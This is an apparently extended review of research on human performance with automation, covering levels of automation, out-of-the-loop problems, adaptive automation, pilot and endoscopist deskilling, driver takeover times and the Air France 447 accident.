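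People who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions after the failure than people who had worked by hand all along. They also had lower situation awareness, in that they still knew the basic facts but understood less well what the facts meant. Both problems were smaller at the intermediate levels. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because someone who only receives a decision does not have to work through the information behind it.

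This was encouraging for designers because it suggested that they could keep much of the benefit of automation while avoiding much of the harm. But "intermediate" covers many arrangements, and later work showed that their effects differ. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) divided a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined their own ten levels of automation by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

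Thirty students tried the levels in a simulation in which coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen. The students had to eliminate the boxes before they reached the centre, but there were too many to eliminate them all, so a good strategy mattered. In some trials, the automation failed three times, and students had to work by hand for a minute each time.

In one experiment, students dealt with the most boxes when they did all the planning and choosing and the computer only helped carry out their choices. They did worse when the computer also helped generate options, perhaps because they had to consider its ideas as well as their own. Sharing a function between a person and a machine is therefore not always better than giving it to one of them.

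Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the fuller account of this research, further complicates the case for the middle course. Having the computer carry out decisions helped while the automation worked, but made people recover less well after it failed. The arrangement that produced the best results in normal operation therefore prepared people poorly for failure, even though it left them in charge of every decision. People also had better situation awareness when the computer selected the option, the opposite of what the 1995 experiment would suggest.

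### Combining 18 experiments

In 2014, the psychologist Linda Onnasch and her colleagues, including Wickens and Manzey, combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve performance while the automation worked and worsen performance when it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

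Degree of automation has no unit of measurement, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment, with working by hand lowest. One condition ranked above another if it automated a later stage, automated a stage more fully, or both. These rules cannot rank a system that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a late stage, but none of the experiments compared such systems.

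The team then ranked the results of each experiment, treating two conditions as tied unless the original researchers had found a statistically significant difference. To see how well the two rankings agreed, they used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of conditions. If the two rankings order C pairs the same way and D pairs in opposite ways, and there are no ties, tau is (C − D) divided by the number of pairs. It ranges from 1, when the rankings agree completely, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

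Suppose that an experiment has three degrees of automation. After a failure, people do significantly worse with the highest degree than with the other two, which do not differ from each other. Two of the three pairs are then in opposite orders, and the third is tied. With the usual correction for ties, tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82. The averages across experiments were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Results as automation increased |
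|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | 12 better, 3 no relationship, 1 worse |
| Performance after a failure | 9 | −.337 | 5 worse, 3 no clear relationship, 1 better |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | 5 worse, 4 no relationship, 2 better |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | 6 lower, 4 no relationship, 2 higher |

These figures measure how consistently the results went in one direction, not how large the effects were. A tau of −.337 does not mean that performance fell by a third. A small delay and a disastrous one give the same ranking if both are statistically significant. Because non-significant differences count as ties, an experiment with too few participants to detect an effect looks the same as one that found no effect.

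There is strong evidence that automation helps in routine work, but weaker evidence that more automation makes failures worse. The evidence on failures comes from only nine experiments, and the result for situation awareness was barely statistically significant (p = .049).

Onnasch and her colleagues also found that the trade-off was stronger when automation went beyond gathering or analysing information and helped select actions. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a failure. In the hospital, the first kind would be a program that alerts the doctor to probable sepsis, and the second would be one that also recommends an antibiotic.

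A plausible reason for such a boundary is that a doctor who has to choose the treatment must think about the patient's condition, and so will have a better idea of what to do if the program stops. Onnasch and her colleagues connected this with the generation effect, people's tendency to remember something better if they produced it themselves.

The −.90 figure is much less secure than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of Onnasch's team had run both. The team also looked for effects of participants' expertise, the number of tasks and the type of display, among other factors, and found none. When researchers try several explanations after seeing the data, one may fit by chance. The boundary is a good hypothesis for designers to test, but two experiments are too few to establish a general rule.

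The results also gave little support to the idea that a medium degree of automation is best. Each step up seemed to bring both a benefit and a risk, so its value depends on how often the automation fails. If a step brings a benefit b each time the automation works and an extra loss c each time it fails, and the automation fails with probability p, the step is worth taking when (1 − p)b is greater than pc. For example, if more automation saves one minute when it works but adds 200 minutes of work when it fails, it saves time overall if it fails in fewer than one in 201 cases. The automation must be far more reliable if a failure can kill someone.

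### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

All but four of the 18 experiments used students. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) looked at the remaining four and found little support for the lumberjack effect. More automation improved the routine performance of airline pilots in one experiment, but it made military personnel worse at an unfamiliar task in another. It made no significant difference in the other two. One of these tested air traffic controllers and found no effect on any of the six measures that Onnasch and her colleagues used.

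A lack of significant differences may simply mean that an experiment was small. Endsley later pointed out that one of the two military experiments had six participants and the other three per condition. The 20 controllers did somewhat better by hand than with an aid that had become unreliable, though the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = .14). Jamieson and Skraaning were right that there was little evidence from experts, but that evidence did not show that experts were immune.

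They then reported their own test in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight licensed crews worked in a full nuclear power plant simulator. For about half an hour, each crew tested the system that relieves excess pressure, opening and closing 16 valves. Each crew worked under four conditions, following the procedure by hand in one and using a computerised procedure system at a different degree of automation in each of the other three.

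One relief valve always stuck open, and the automation could not go on to the next step. After a second disturbance, the reactor shut down automatically, which brought the faulty valve into use again. The crew had to close another valve quickly to keep the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant.

Crews handled the fault about as well at every degree of automation, and their workload did not change significantly. Their situation awareness, as Jamieson and Skraaning measured it, rose with more automation, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The degree of automation accounted for 30% of the variation in situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

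Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important was that the valve had failed while the procedure system still worked. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself breaks down or gives bad advice.

Their objection to the measure of situation awareness is also convincing. After each session, operators rated how important eight plant parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Skraaning and Jamieson replied in 2024 that the fault had recurred throughout the session, so knowing what mattered was part of managing it. They also noted that the 2014 analysis had counted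 indirect signs, such as failing to notice a mistake by the automation, as evidence of poor awareness. That criticism is fair, but it does not make their own measure any better at showing whether crews knew the current state of the plant.

Wickens and colleagues also thought that eight crews might be too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded by adding data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time or task performance. They estimated that this larger analysis had 94% statistical power, so it would probably have detected an effect of the size they assumed. This largely answers the objection, although a smaller effect could still matter in a nuclear plant.

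The other two objections are weaker. The researchers did not measure routine performance, so they could not test the whole trade-off, but they could still test whether crews with more automation handled a fault worse. Operators also reported feeling more out of the loop as automation increased, as the model predicts. Skraaning and Jamieson suggested this might reflect unfamiliarity with the new system or a dislike of automation. The ratings still show that operators saw a problem, even if it did not affect their performance.

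Endsley joined the dispute in 2024, objecting that crews would have expected a stuck valve after their first session. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the solution was far from obvious and that some crews never found it. Endsley also argued that the lumberjack effect means automation makes people more likely to lose track, not that they certainly will. This is true, but a higher probability of trouble should still lower average performance if enough crews take part. Repeated findings of no difference would therefore count against the model, though one series of experiments in one simulator cannot refute it.

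Endsley gave more weight to real accidents. In a published list of 26 automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents, she classified 58% as involving people who were out of the loop or had poor situation awareness. The crews in these cases were experienced, but the list includes no comparable flights with less automation, so it cannot show that less automation would have prevented the accidents.

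The 2014 analysis supports the trade-off for fairly simple laboratory tasks that people can learn in a few hours. The nuclear study shows that experienced crews do not necessarily handle an equipment fault worse when they have more automation. Neither shows how such crews would perform if a highly automated procedure system gave them wrong instructions. Wickens and colleagues accepted that it was still an open question whether the trade-off applied to complex real work.

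### What counts as an automation failure?

The disagreement about the valve led to a broader one. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson published a classification of automation failures. They thought experimenters relied too heavily on simulating automation that suddenly stops working, while failures in real plants and aircraft are often more complicated. Fifteen commentaries on the classification appeared alongside their reply.

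They called a simple loss of function, such as one caused by a power cut, an elementary failure. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed but in conditions it was not designed for, or it may hide a broken component by compensating for it, as the autopilot did on the Boeing 747 over the Pacific. An interaction breakdown can occur when a machine has modes its users do not know about. The autothrottle on Asiana flight 214 worked as Boeing had designed it to, but from the pilots' point of view it had failed to control the speed.

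Endsley disagreed with Skraaning and Jamieson about much else, but she accepted that the stuck valve represented many automation failures. If she is right, the main objection of Wickens and colleagues is weaker, because a crew has to cope when the automation cannot continue, whatever stopped it. But a machine that stops is easier to notice than one that continues with a wrong answer, so the nuclear study is better evidence of how crews handle a visible fault than of how well they detect a hidden one.

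She also objected that no evidence showed that people respond differently to each category of failure. Skraaning and Jamieson agreed that this needed testing, and had begun to study systemic failures in the simulator. They had little earlier work to draw on. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed driving experiments and found only two that had used systemic failures.

An air traffic control experiment published in 2025 shows that it matters which part of the automation fails. The 192 participants had to detect aircraft on conflicting courses. Some had a low degree of automation, which highlighted conflicts and near misses and left people to resolve the conflicts. Others had a high degree, which resolved conflicts itself, and some had both. The automation failed once. The researchers compared how many people missed the failure in each group with how many missed it when they had only the high degree of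 automation:

| Automation provided | What failed | Change in share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting and resolving | Resolving only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Highlighting and resolving | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When the highlighting worked, people also noticed 23.6 seconds sooner that the other system had failed. But when the highlighting failed, they often missed the conflict, apparently because they had come to rely on it to show them where to look. The group with only highlighting kept responsibility for every action, yet missed the failure far more often than the group whose automation resolved conflicts.

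This does not directly contradict the 2014 analysis, which looked at how well people resumed a task by hand after the automation broke down. People who have kept making the decisions may resume the work well, but they first have to notice that they need to. Leaving action selection to people therefore protects them less than the boundary suggests if they depend on a machine to find the cases that require action.

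A second layer of automation can help people catch errors in the first, but only if the two do not fail together. If the program that highlights conflicts and the program that resolves them use the same faulty radar data, both may miss the same aircraft. Designers could reduce this risk by giving the two programs separate sources of information, or by showing people the original data so they can check for themselves.

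### Airlines that abandoned fixed levels

Several airlines tried to turn levels of automation into working rules and later abandoned the attempt. A 2013 report on flight-deck automation, prepared for the US aviation regulator and cited by Jamieson and Skraaning, found that the airlines' first policies arranged cockpit automation in a strict hierarchy. After pilots had trained and flown under these policies, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed and changed the policies to let pilots use whatever combination of features suited the situation.

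Pilots can switch the main automated features on and off independently. One pilot may steer by hand while the autothrottle controls the speed, and another may leave the steering to the autopilot and set the thrust by hand. Neither aircraft is clearly more automated than the other, so an instruction to "go down one level" would be ambiguous, and a pilot in difficulty needs to know exactly which feature to disconnect.

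Engineers who automate oil drilling had a similar experience. At a workshop in 2014, a software architect from the oilfield company Schlumberger said his technical group had reviewed two of the scales, including Sheridan and Verplank's, over several meetings. He asked whether anyone present found them useful, and nobody did. Jamieson and Skraaning take such cases as a reason to consider abandoning levels of automation. When they worked on designs for highly automated nuclear plants, they needed to know, for example, whether operators should deal with many separate automated systems or with one that coordinates the rest. They found no useful guidance in research on levels.

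These experiences show that a single scale of automation levels is a poor basis for cockpit rules or drilling rig design, but how work is divided may still affect people. Without using numbered levels, designers can still ask what a person would need to know and do if the automation of each function stopped, and whether their normal work would prepare them for it. Letting pilots choose their own combination of automation does not guarantee this preparation, because they may choose the same comfortable combination on every flight and rarely practise anything else.

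## Does regular manual work preserve attention and skill?

Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift to remedy a lack of practice. This might keep people alert enough to catch the machine's next failure, or preserve their ability to do the job by hand years later. Each effect needs its own evidence, because a person can be alert without being skilled, and vice versa.

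### Machines that hand work back

Most research on alertness concerns adaptive automation, in which the machine shifts work between itself and the person as conditions change. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes the aim as keeping the person's workload within a suitable range. The machine takes on more work when the person is overloaded and gives some back when things are quiet.

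The designer has to choose what triggers a switch:

- **Events.** The machine might take over a task whenever an aircraft comes under attack. This is simple, but it ignores how the pilot is actually coping.
- **Performance.** The machine hands a task back when the person starts missing faults. This suits the individual, but someone who is only monitoring does very little that a machine can measure.
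- **Physiological signals.** Heart rate, pupil size and brain activity are available even when the person is doing nothing, but they are indirect signs of workload.
- **A model.** The machine switches when people in general are likely to be doing badly, for example after 40 minutes of monitoring.

A system can also combine these. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the machine collects signals about the person and the task, uses them to estimate the person's workload, and acts when the estimate approaches a threshold.

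In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested whether people monitor an automated task better after doing it by hand for a while. Participants did the same simulated flight tasks as in the 1993 complacency experiment, and again had to catch the engine malfunctions that an automated routine missed. In the middle of the second of three 30-minute sessions, one group took over the engine monitoring for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In a second group, only people whose detection had fallen short of a set standard took over. The control groups never took over the engine monitoring.

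All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual work, the two groups that had done it caught significantly more. The team had already reported figures from an experiment of the same design in a US Navy collection edited by Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*. Participants caught about 35% of failures before the manual period, and those in the two adaptive groups caught about 62% afterwards. In a previous experiment, people who did all the monitoring by hand had caught over 75%. If the experiments are comparable, ten minutes of manual work reversed roughly two-thirds of the drop in detection under automation.

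Experienced pilots improved too, although they started from a higher level. The benefit faded with time. In another experiment, however, a second manual period half an hour after the first improved detection again.

The reason the manual period worked is less clear. Parasuraman and his colleagues thought it renewed people's involvement in the task. But people who monitor the engines by hand have to deal with every malfunction, not just those the automation misses, so they also get a burst of practice with frequent targets. Wolfe and his colleagues found that such bursts help people find rare targets later. If the practice explains the benefit, planting faults might work as well as taking the automation away.

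The experiments also provide little evidence about which trigger is best. Both methods produced similar results, but average detection was so low that most people in the performance-based group probably fell short of the standard and received the same treatment as the other group. We also can't assume that ten minutes of manual work would help someone catch a failure that happens once a year, because in a related experiment by the same laboratory, the automated routine missed two to seven malfunctions every ten minutes.

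Frequent switching might also cause problems. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, had people alternate between manual and automated control every ten minutes. Automating one task generally helped with the others, though the benefit shrank with practice, and people did not perform the automated task significantly worse when they resumed manual control. With only six people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small drop in performance. In another experiment in Morrison's collection, performance was worse when people switched more often, but people may also switch more when they are already struggling. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) treats the penalty from each handover as the main obstacle to alternating control in the long term.

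### Who decides when to switch?

A machine that reassigns work by itself can surprise people, who may be busy with something else or may not realise that a task is now theirs. Vogl and colleagues tested the effect of asking first with 24 US Army aviators, who did several simulated flight tasks on a computer. The automation responded to an estimate of their workload. In some sessions it took over a task without consent, and in others the aviator decided whether to activate it.

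Aviators who were asked for consent before control changed hands understood the situation better afterwards. They also judged better when to rely on the automation, and spent less time needlessly checking a task it was doing. Displays of the automation's state and reasons raised workload, which the researchers had expected them to lower, and worsened aviators' understanding of the situation. The researchers recommend asking for consent, and showing explanations only at certain times or on request. All four versions they tested used adaptive automation, so the results help in designing it but don't show whether it is better than a fixed division of work.

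Adaptable automation lets the person decide how to divide the work. In *Adaptable automation for a more human-centered work design?* (2024), Rieth, Onnasch and Hagemann tested it online with 93 novices and 126 air traffic controllers, who did two tasks at once. Some had automation that analysed information, some had automation that also supported decisions, and some could switch between the two. People who could switch felt more autonomous and were highly satisfied, with no loss of performance or increase in workload.

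However, participants could feel more autonomous even though they rarely switched. Deciding who does what takes effort, especially for someone who is already busy. People who rarely make that decision avoid most of the effort, but they also get little variety. Neither setting involved working without automation, so the study supports adaptable automation as a way to make jobs more satisfying but provides little evidence on whether it keeps people in practice.

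People who choose for themselves may also choose badly. Research in Morrison's collection suggested that people with several tasks tend to keep the easier or more rewarding ones, so they might hand over the work they most need to practise. In the same collection, Brian Hilburn and his colleagues raised a possible compromise in which the machine decides during periods of high workload and the person decides during periods of low workload. They had not tested it, and a person with a low workload may be happy to leave things as they are.

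### What pilots forget

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* cites several studies as evidence that adaptive automation also maintains skills. But one of them, the 1996 experiment, measured how well people monitored a machine over 90 minutes. Researchers would have to test people who have used automation for much longer to learn whether skills last.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, mostly in aircraft with a flight computer that handles navigation. A 1971 study had led the researchers to expect some skills to fade faster than others. In that study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and then stopped them flying for four months. Those pilots could still scan the instruments and handle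 the controls, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

The airline pilots showed much the same pattern, even though they flew regularly. Their hand-flying was a little rusty. During the arrival, they missed 8% of their assigned speeds with the autopilot on, 23% when they flew by hand with guidance from a flight director, and 15% when they flew by hand with neither aid. These differences were not statistically significant, and the pilots rarely strayed off course. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised without these aids.

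The pilots had more trouble navigating without the flight computer. All but one could still use the equipment to tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four did not set the correct course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by at least two nautical miles. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without a significant error.

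Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that would have warned the pilots of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. Nearly every pilot noticed and said that something was wrong. But when all the airspeed readings became unreliable, 15 of the 16 followed them until the stall warning went off, and half set it off at least four times. At the first warning, 14 lowered the nose but only five added thrust.

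Casner and colleagues asked the pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time when the flight computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they navigated without it. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = .56). The researchers suggest that pilots can keep these skills by actively following what the computer does. This is plausible, but a correlation among 16 people is weak evidence for it, since someone who daydreams may make more mistakes without having lost any skill.

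The researchers also had no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much anyone had forgotten. They had told the copilot not to offer advice or point out problems, which a colleague on a real flight would do. The study is stronger evidence that experienced pilots have gaps in these skills than it is that automation caused those gaps.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI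 in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after.

Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. This fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference to it.

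But the study was observational, so other changes at the same time could have caused the fall in detection. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and busier doctors may have searched less thoroughly. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and did not know why 37% of the patients had a colonoscopy. Detection also fell most at the clinics where it had been highest, as one would expect if their rates in the earlier three months had been high by chance.

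The results with AI also suggest that the patients had changed. On AI days, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without AI a few months earlier, although the difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues think trials may overstate the benefit of AI, because doctors who are used to it do worse in the comparison group, where they work without it. A change in the patients would be a simpler explanation for why detection fell both with and without AI.

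Three months is a short time for doctors who averaged almost 28 years' experience to lose a skill. The researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, the doctors could still find adenomas but were not looking as hard, which is a problem of attention.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for a loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI altogether. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Their measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, so the Norwegian and Polish percentages are not directly comparable:

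| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's results were significantly different after the AI was removed, which is reassuring but does not rule out some loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI had not helped them, so they may never have come to depend on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

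The two studies can also both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may lower unaided performance only while people keep using it. One possible reason is that doctors start looking properly again once they stop expecting help.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against deskilling. The researchers put AI in half the examination rooms at one hospital and followed its doctors for three years. Adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, though three years of extra experience could have offset a harmful effect. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found that the Polish study was still the only one with direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI.

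### Rules that require practice

Regulators have long required pilots to stay in practice, but the older rules address pilots who stop flying. Casner and colleagues note that a pilot in the United States can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, while the limit for flying on instruments is six months. This fits the 1971 finding that thinking skills fade faster. But the pilots in Casner's study had flown an average of 623 hours in the past year, and such rules do little for someone who flies every week with the autopilot on.

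In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert asking airlines to encourage manual flying when conditions are suitable. Since 2019, its rules have required airline pilots to practise certain tasks by hand in a simulator, including arrivals, departures and flying with unreliable airspeed readings. Many airlines let pilots occasionally turn off the automation on ordinary flights.

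Whether regular manual flying preserves skill probably depends on what pilots practise. Of the 16 pilots in the 2014 study, 11 at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on. This exercises the steering skills that last fairly well anyway, while the automation still calculates where the aircraft should go. Casner and colleagues recommend practising without the flight director, and practising navigation and diagnosis, perhaps on computer-based simulators.

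Even practice at diagnosis may not be enough. Seven of the pilots said their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues think such training may be limited to a few familiar faults. The study had so few pilots that it could have missed a moderate benefit, and the researchers had not assigned them to different training. Researchers could test this properly by giving pilots different amounts and kinds of practice, then measuring a year later how well they handle a failure they have never encountered.

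Some cancer specialists interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggested similar rules for medicine, requiring doctors to do a certain amount of work without AI. For example, radiologists would still outline structures on scans by hand.

The Polish clinics had, in effect, already tried this, since their doctors still did 47% of the colonoscopies in the study without AI after it was introduced. If exposure to AI caused the fall in detection, doing nearly half the work without it did not prevent that fall. A quota of manual work might still preserve the underlying skill, but it cannot make people concentrate when the automation is off.

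A hospital also has to weigh any loss of skill against the benefit of using AI all the time. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell slightly at the others. A patient at a hospital with AI is better off when it is on, even if the doctor has become somewhat worse without it. Practice days without AI would therefore deprive some patients of its help, unless doctors can practise on recordings or have the AI check their work afterwards.

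Trainees may need different rules because they haven't yet acquired the skill. According to an editorial accompanying the American study, AI could hide a trainee's weaknesses until the trainee has to work without it. The Norwegian trial found no harm to its less experienced doctors, but all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. The trial therefore can't show what happens to doctors who learn with AI from their first day.

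## Can a person take over in time?

A person who has stayed attentive and kept their manual skill may still get control back too late to use either. A car travelling at 30 metres a second, about 67 miles an hour, covers 150 metres during a five-second takeover. How much time people need depends on how a takeover is defined.

### From first reaction to steady control

Suppose that an automated car is approaching a broken-down lorry while its driver reads a phone. To take over, the driver has to:

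1. **notice** that the car needs help
2. **look** at the road
3. **understand** that the lorry is stationary and see what the traffic alongside is doing
4. **choose** between braking and changing lanes
5. **act**, with hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals
6. **stabilise** the car on its new course.

A startled driver may grab the wheel or hit the brake before understanding what is wrong. Most experimenters stop timing when the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button, so a driver with a short "takeover time" may have reacted but not yet be in control. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) therefore separates the time to a driver's first conscious response from the time until the driver has changed lanes or stopped.

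Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how long drivers take to regain steady control after automation switches off. In a driving simulator, they switched it off either at regular intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for a certain time. In both cases, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane, long enough for a car at 30 metres a second to travel more than a kilometre. After about the first ten seconds, drivers steered more steadily if the switch had been predictable. Slightly unsteady steering does little harm on an empty road, but it can be dangerous if the driver has to swerve round a lorry in the first few seconds.

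### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds.

The mean takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a driver needs. It is an average of averages, which hides slow individuals. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that collisions come from the outliers. Zhang and colleagues also found that times varied more between people in conditions where the average was longer (r = .82). *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) describes an experiment in which Alexander Eriksson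 and Neville Stanton gave drivers no reason to hurry, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. Eriksson and Stanton advise designers to plan for the range.

However, a driver who takes over slowly may have been able to do it faster. In one study that Zhang and colleagues reviewed, drivers had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average, while drivers in another braked for a bright red stop sign in 0.87 seconds. The average was 3.95 seconds when urgency was low and 2.25 seconds when it was high.

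To find out what else matters, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same experiments:

| Comparison | Difference in average takeover time | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time available rather than less | 1.35 seconds longer | Six or more |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds longer | Six or more |
| Eyes closed rather than alert | 1.19 seconds longer | Five or fewer |
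| Other traffic rather than none | 0.49 seconds longer | Five or fewer |
| Hands-free visual task rather than no task | 0.29 seconds longer | Six or more |
| Second takeover rather than first | 1.00 second shorter | Six or more |
| Request to take over rather than no request | 0.58 seconds shorter | Six or more |
| Request by sound or vibration rather than by sight alone | 1.41 seconds shorter | Five or fewer |

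Age had no consistent effect on takeover time. Practice did have an effect, so the overall mean is probably optimistic. Someone who has already taken over once in an experiment knows what to expect, while a driver in a real emergency may be doing it for the first time in months. At about 110 km/h, each extra second adds 30 metres to the distance the car travels before the driver takes over.

A few seconds can decide whether a car stops in time. Suppose a driver travelling at 30 metres per second gets seven seconds' warning of a stationary lorry, which is then 210 metres ahead. Hard braking on a dry road slows the car by 7 metres per second every second, so a driver who starts braking after t seconds stops in 30t + 30²/(2 × 7) metres, or about 30t + 64. A driver who brakes after 2.72 seconds stops in 146 metres. One who brakes after five seconds needs 214 metres and hits the lorry at about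 17 miles an hour, and one who takes ten seconds to brake hits it at full speed.

### When the machine gives no warning

In most of these experiments, the car issued a takeover request to the driver. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from conditions without one. A car cannot issue a request for an error it does not detect, so the driver first has to notice that something is wrong. The time this takes adds to the takeover time and has no upper limit.

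A takeover request saved only about half a second on average, but this figure may understate the danger of silent failures. Average takeover times leave out people who never took over. The experimenters also had to start timing from a definite event, such as an obstacle appearing. On a real road, an automated car may instead drift gradually towards a barrier, and the driver may react too late or not at all, as in many of the Tesla Autopilot crashes.

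The handover can also go badly if the system tells a person to take over but does not identify the problem. Investigators of two kinds of airliner accident compared what designers had expected pilots to do with what the pilots did.

### Air France flight 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The computers received conflicting speeds, and the autopilot disconnected, and then so did the system that controls engine thrust. The captain was resting, so two copilots were at the controls. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

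The French accident investigation authority, known as the BEA, set out what the safety assessment had assumed in BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). It assumed that the crew would keep the aircraft steady, quickly recognise that the airspeed readings were unreliable, and, if necessary, set the nose angle and thrust given in a procedure. The crew did something very different:

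| Step | What happened | Time after the autopilot disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | An alarm sounded, and one copilot said "I have the controls". | Almost immediately |
| Act | He made large movements to level the wings and pulled the nose up. | Within seconds |
| Understand | The other copilot said "we've lost the speeds". | 11 seconds |
| Choose | Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed. | Never |
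| Stabilise | The aircraft climbed and slowed until a continuous stall warning began. The crew never recovered control. | 46 seconds |

By the usual measure, this was an extremely fast takeover. However, the copilot acted before either pilot understood the situation. His actions turned a temporary loss of airspeed readings into a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. The left-hand display showed the wrong airspeed for only 29 seconds. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute.

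The cockpit's design made the problem harder to understand. The computers had detected that the measured speeds disagreed, but the display listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. The flight director's guidance disappeared and reappeared, and at times it directed the pilot to raise the nose. The stall warning could also mislead, because it stopped when the measured speed was so low that the computers rejected the readings it relied on. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

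The copilots had also never practised hand-flying at high altitude, so lack of skill may have contributed as much as lack of time. BEA investigators studied earlier flights on which A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings. Those crews had not followed the procedure properly either, and many had doubted the stall warning, but they had stayed close to their flight path. This suggests that most crews can cope with a sudden handover of this kind even if they don't diagnose the problem correctly, as long as they don't make large control movements.

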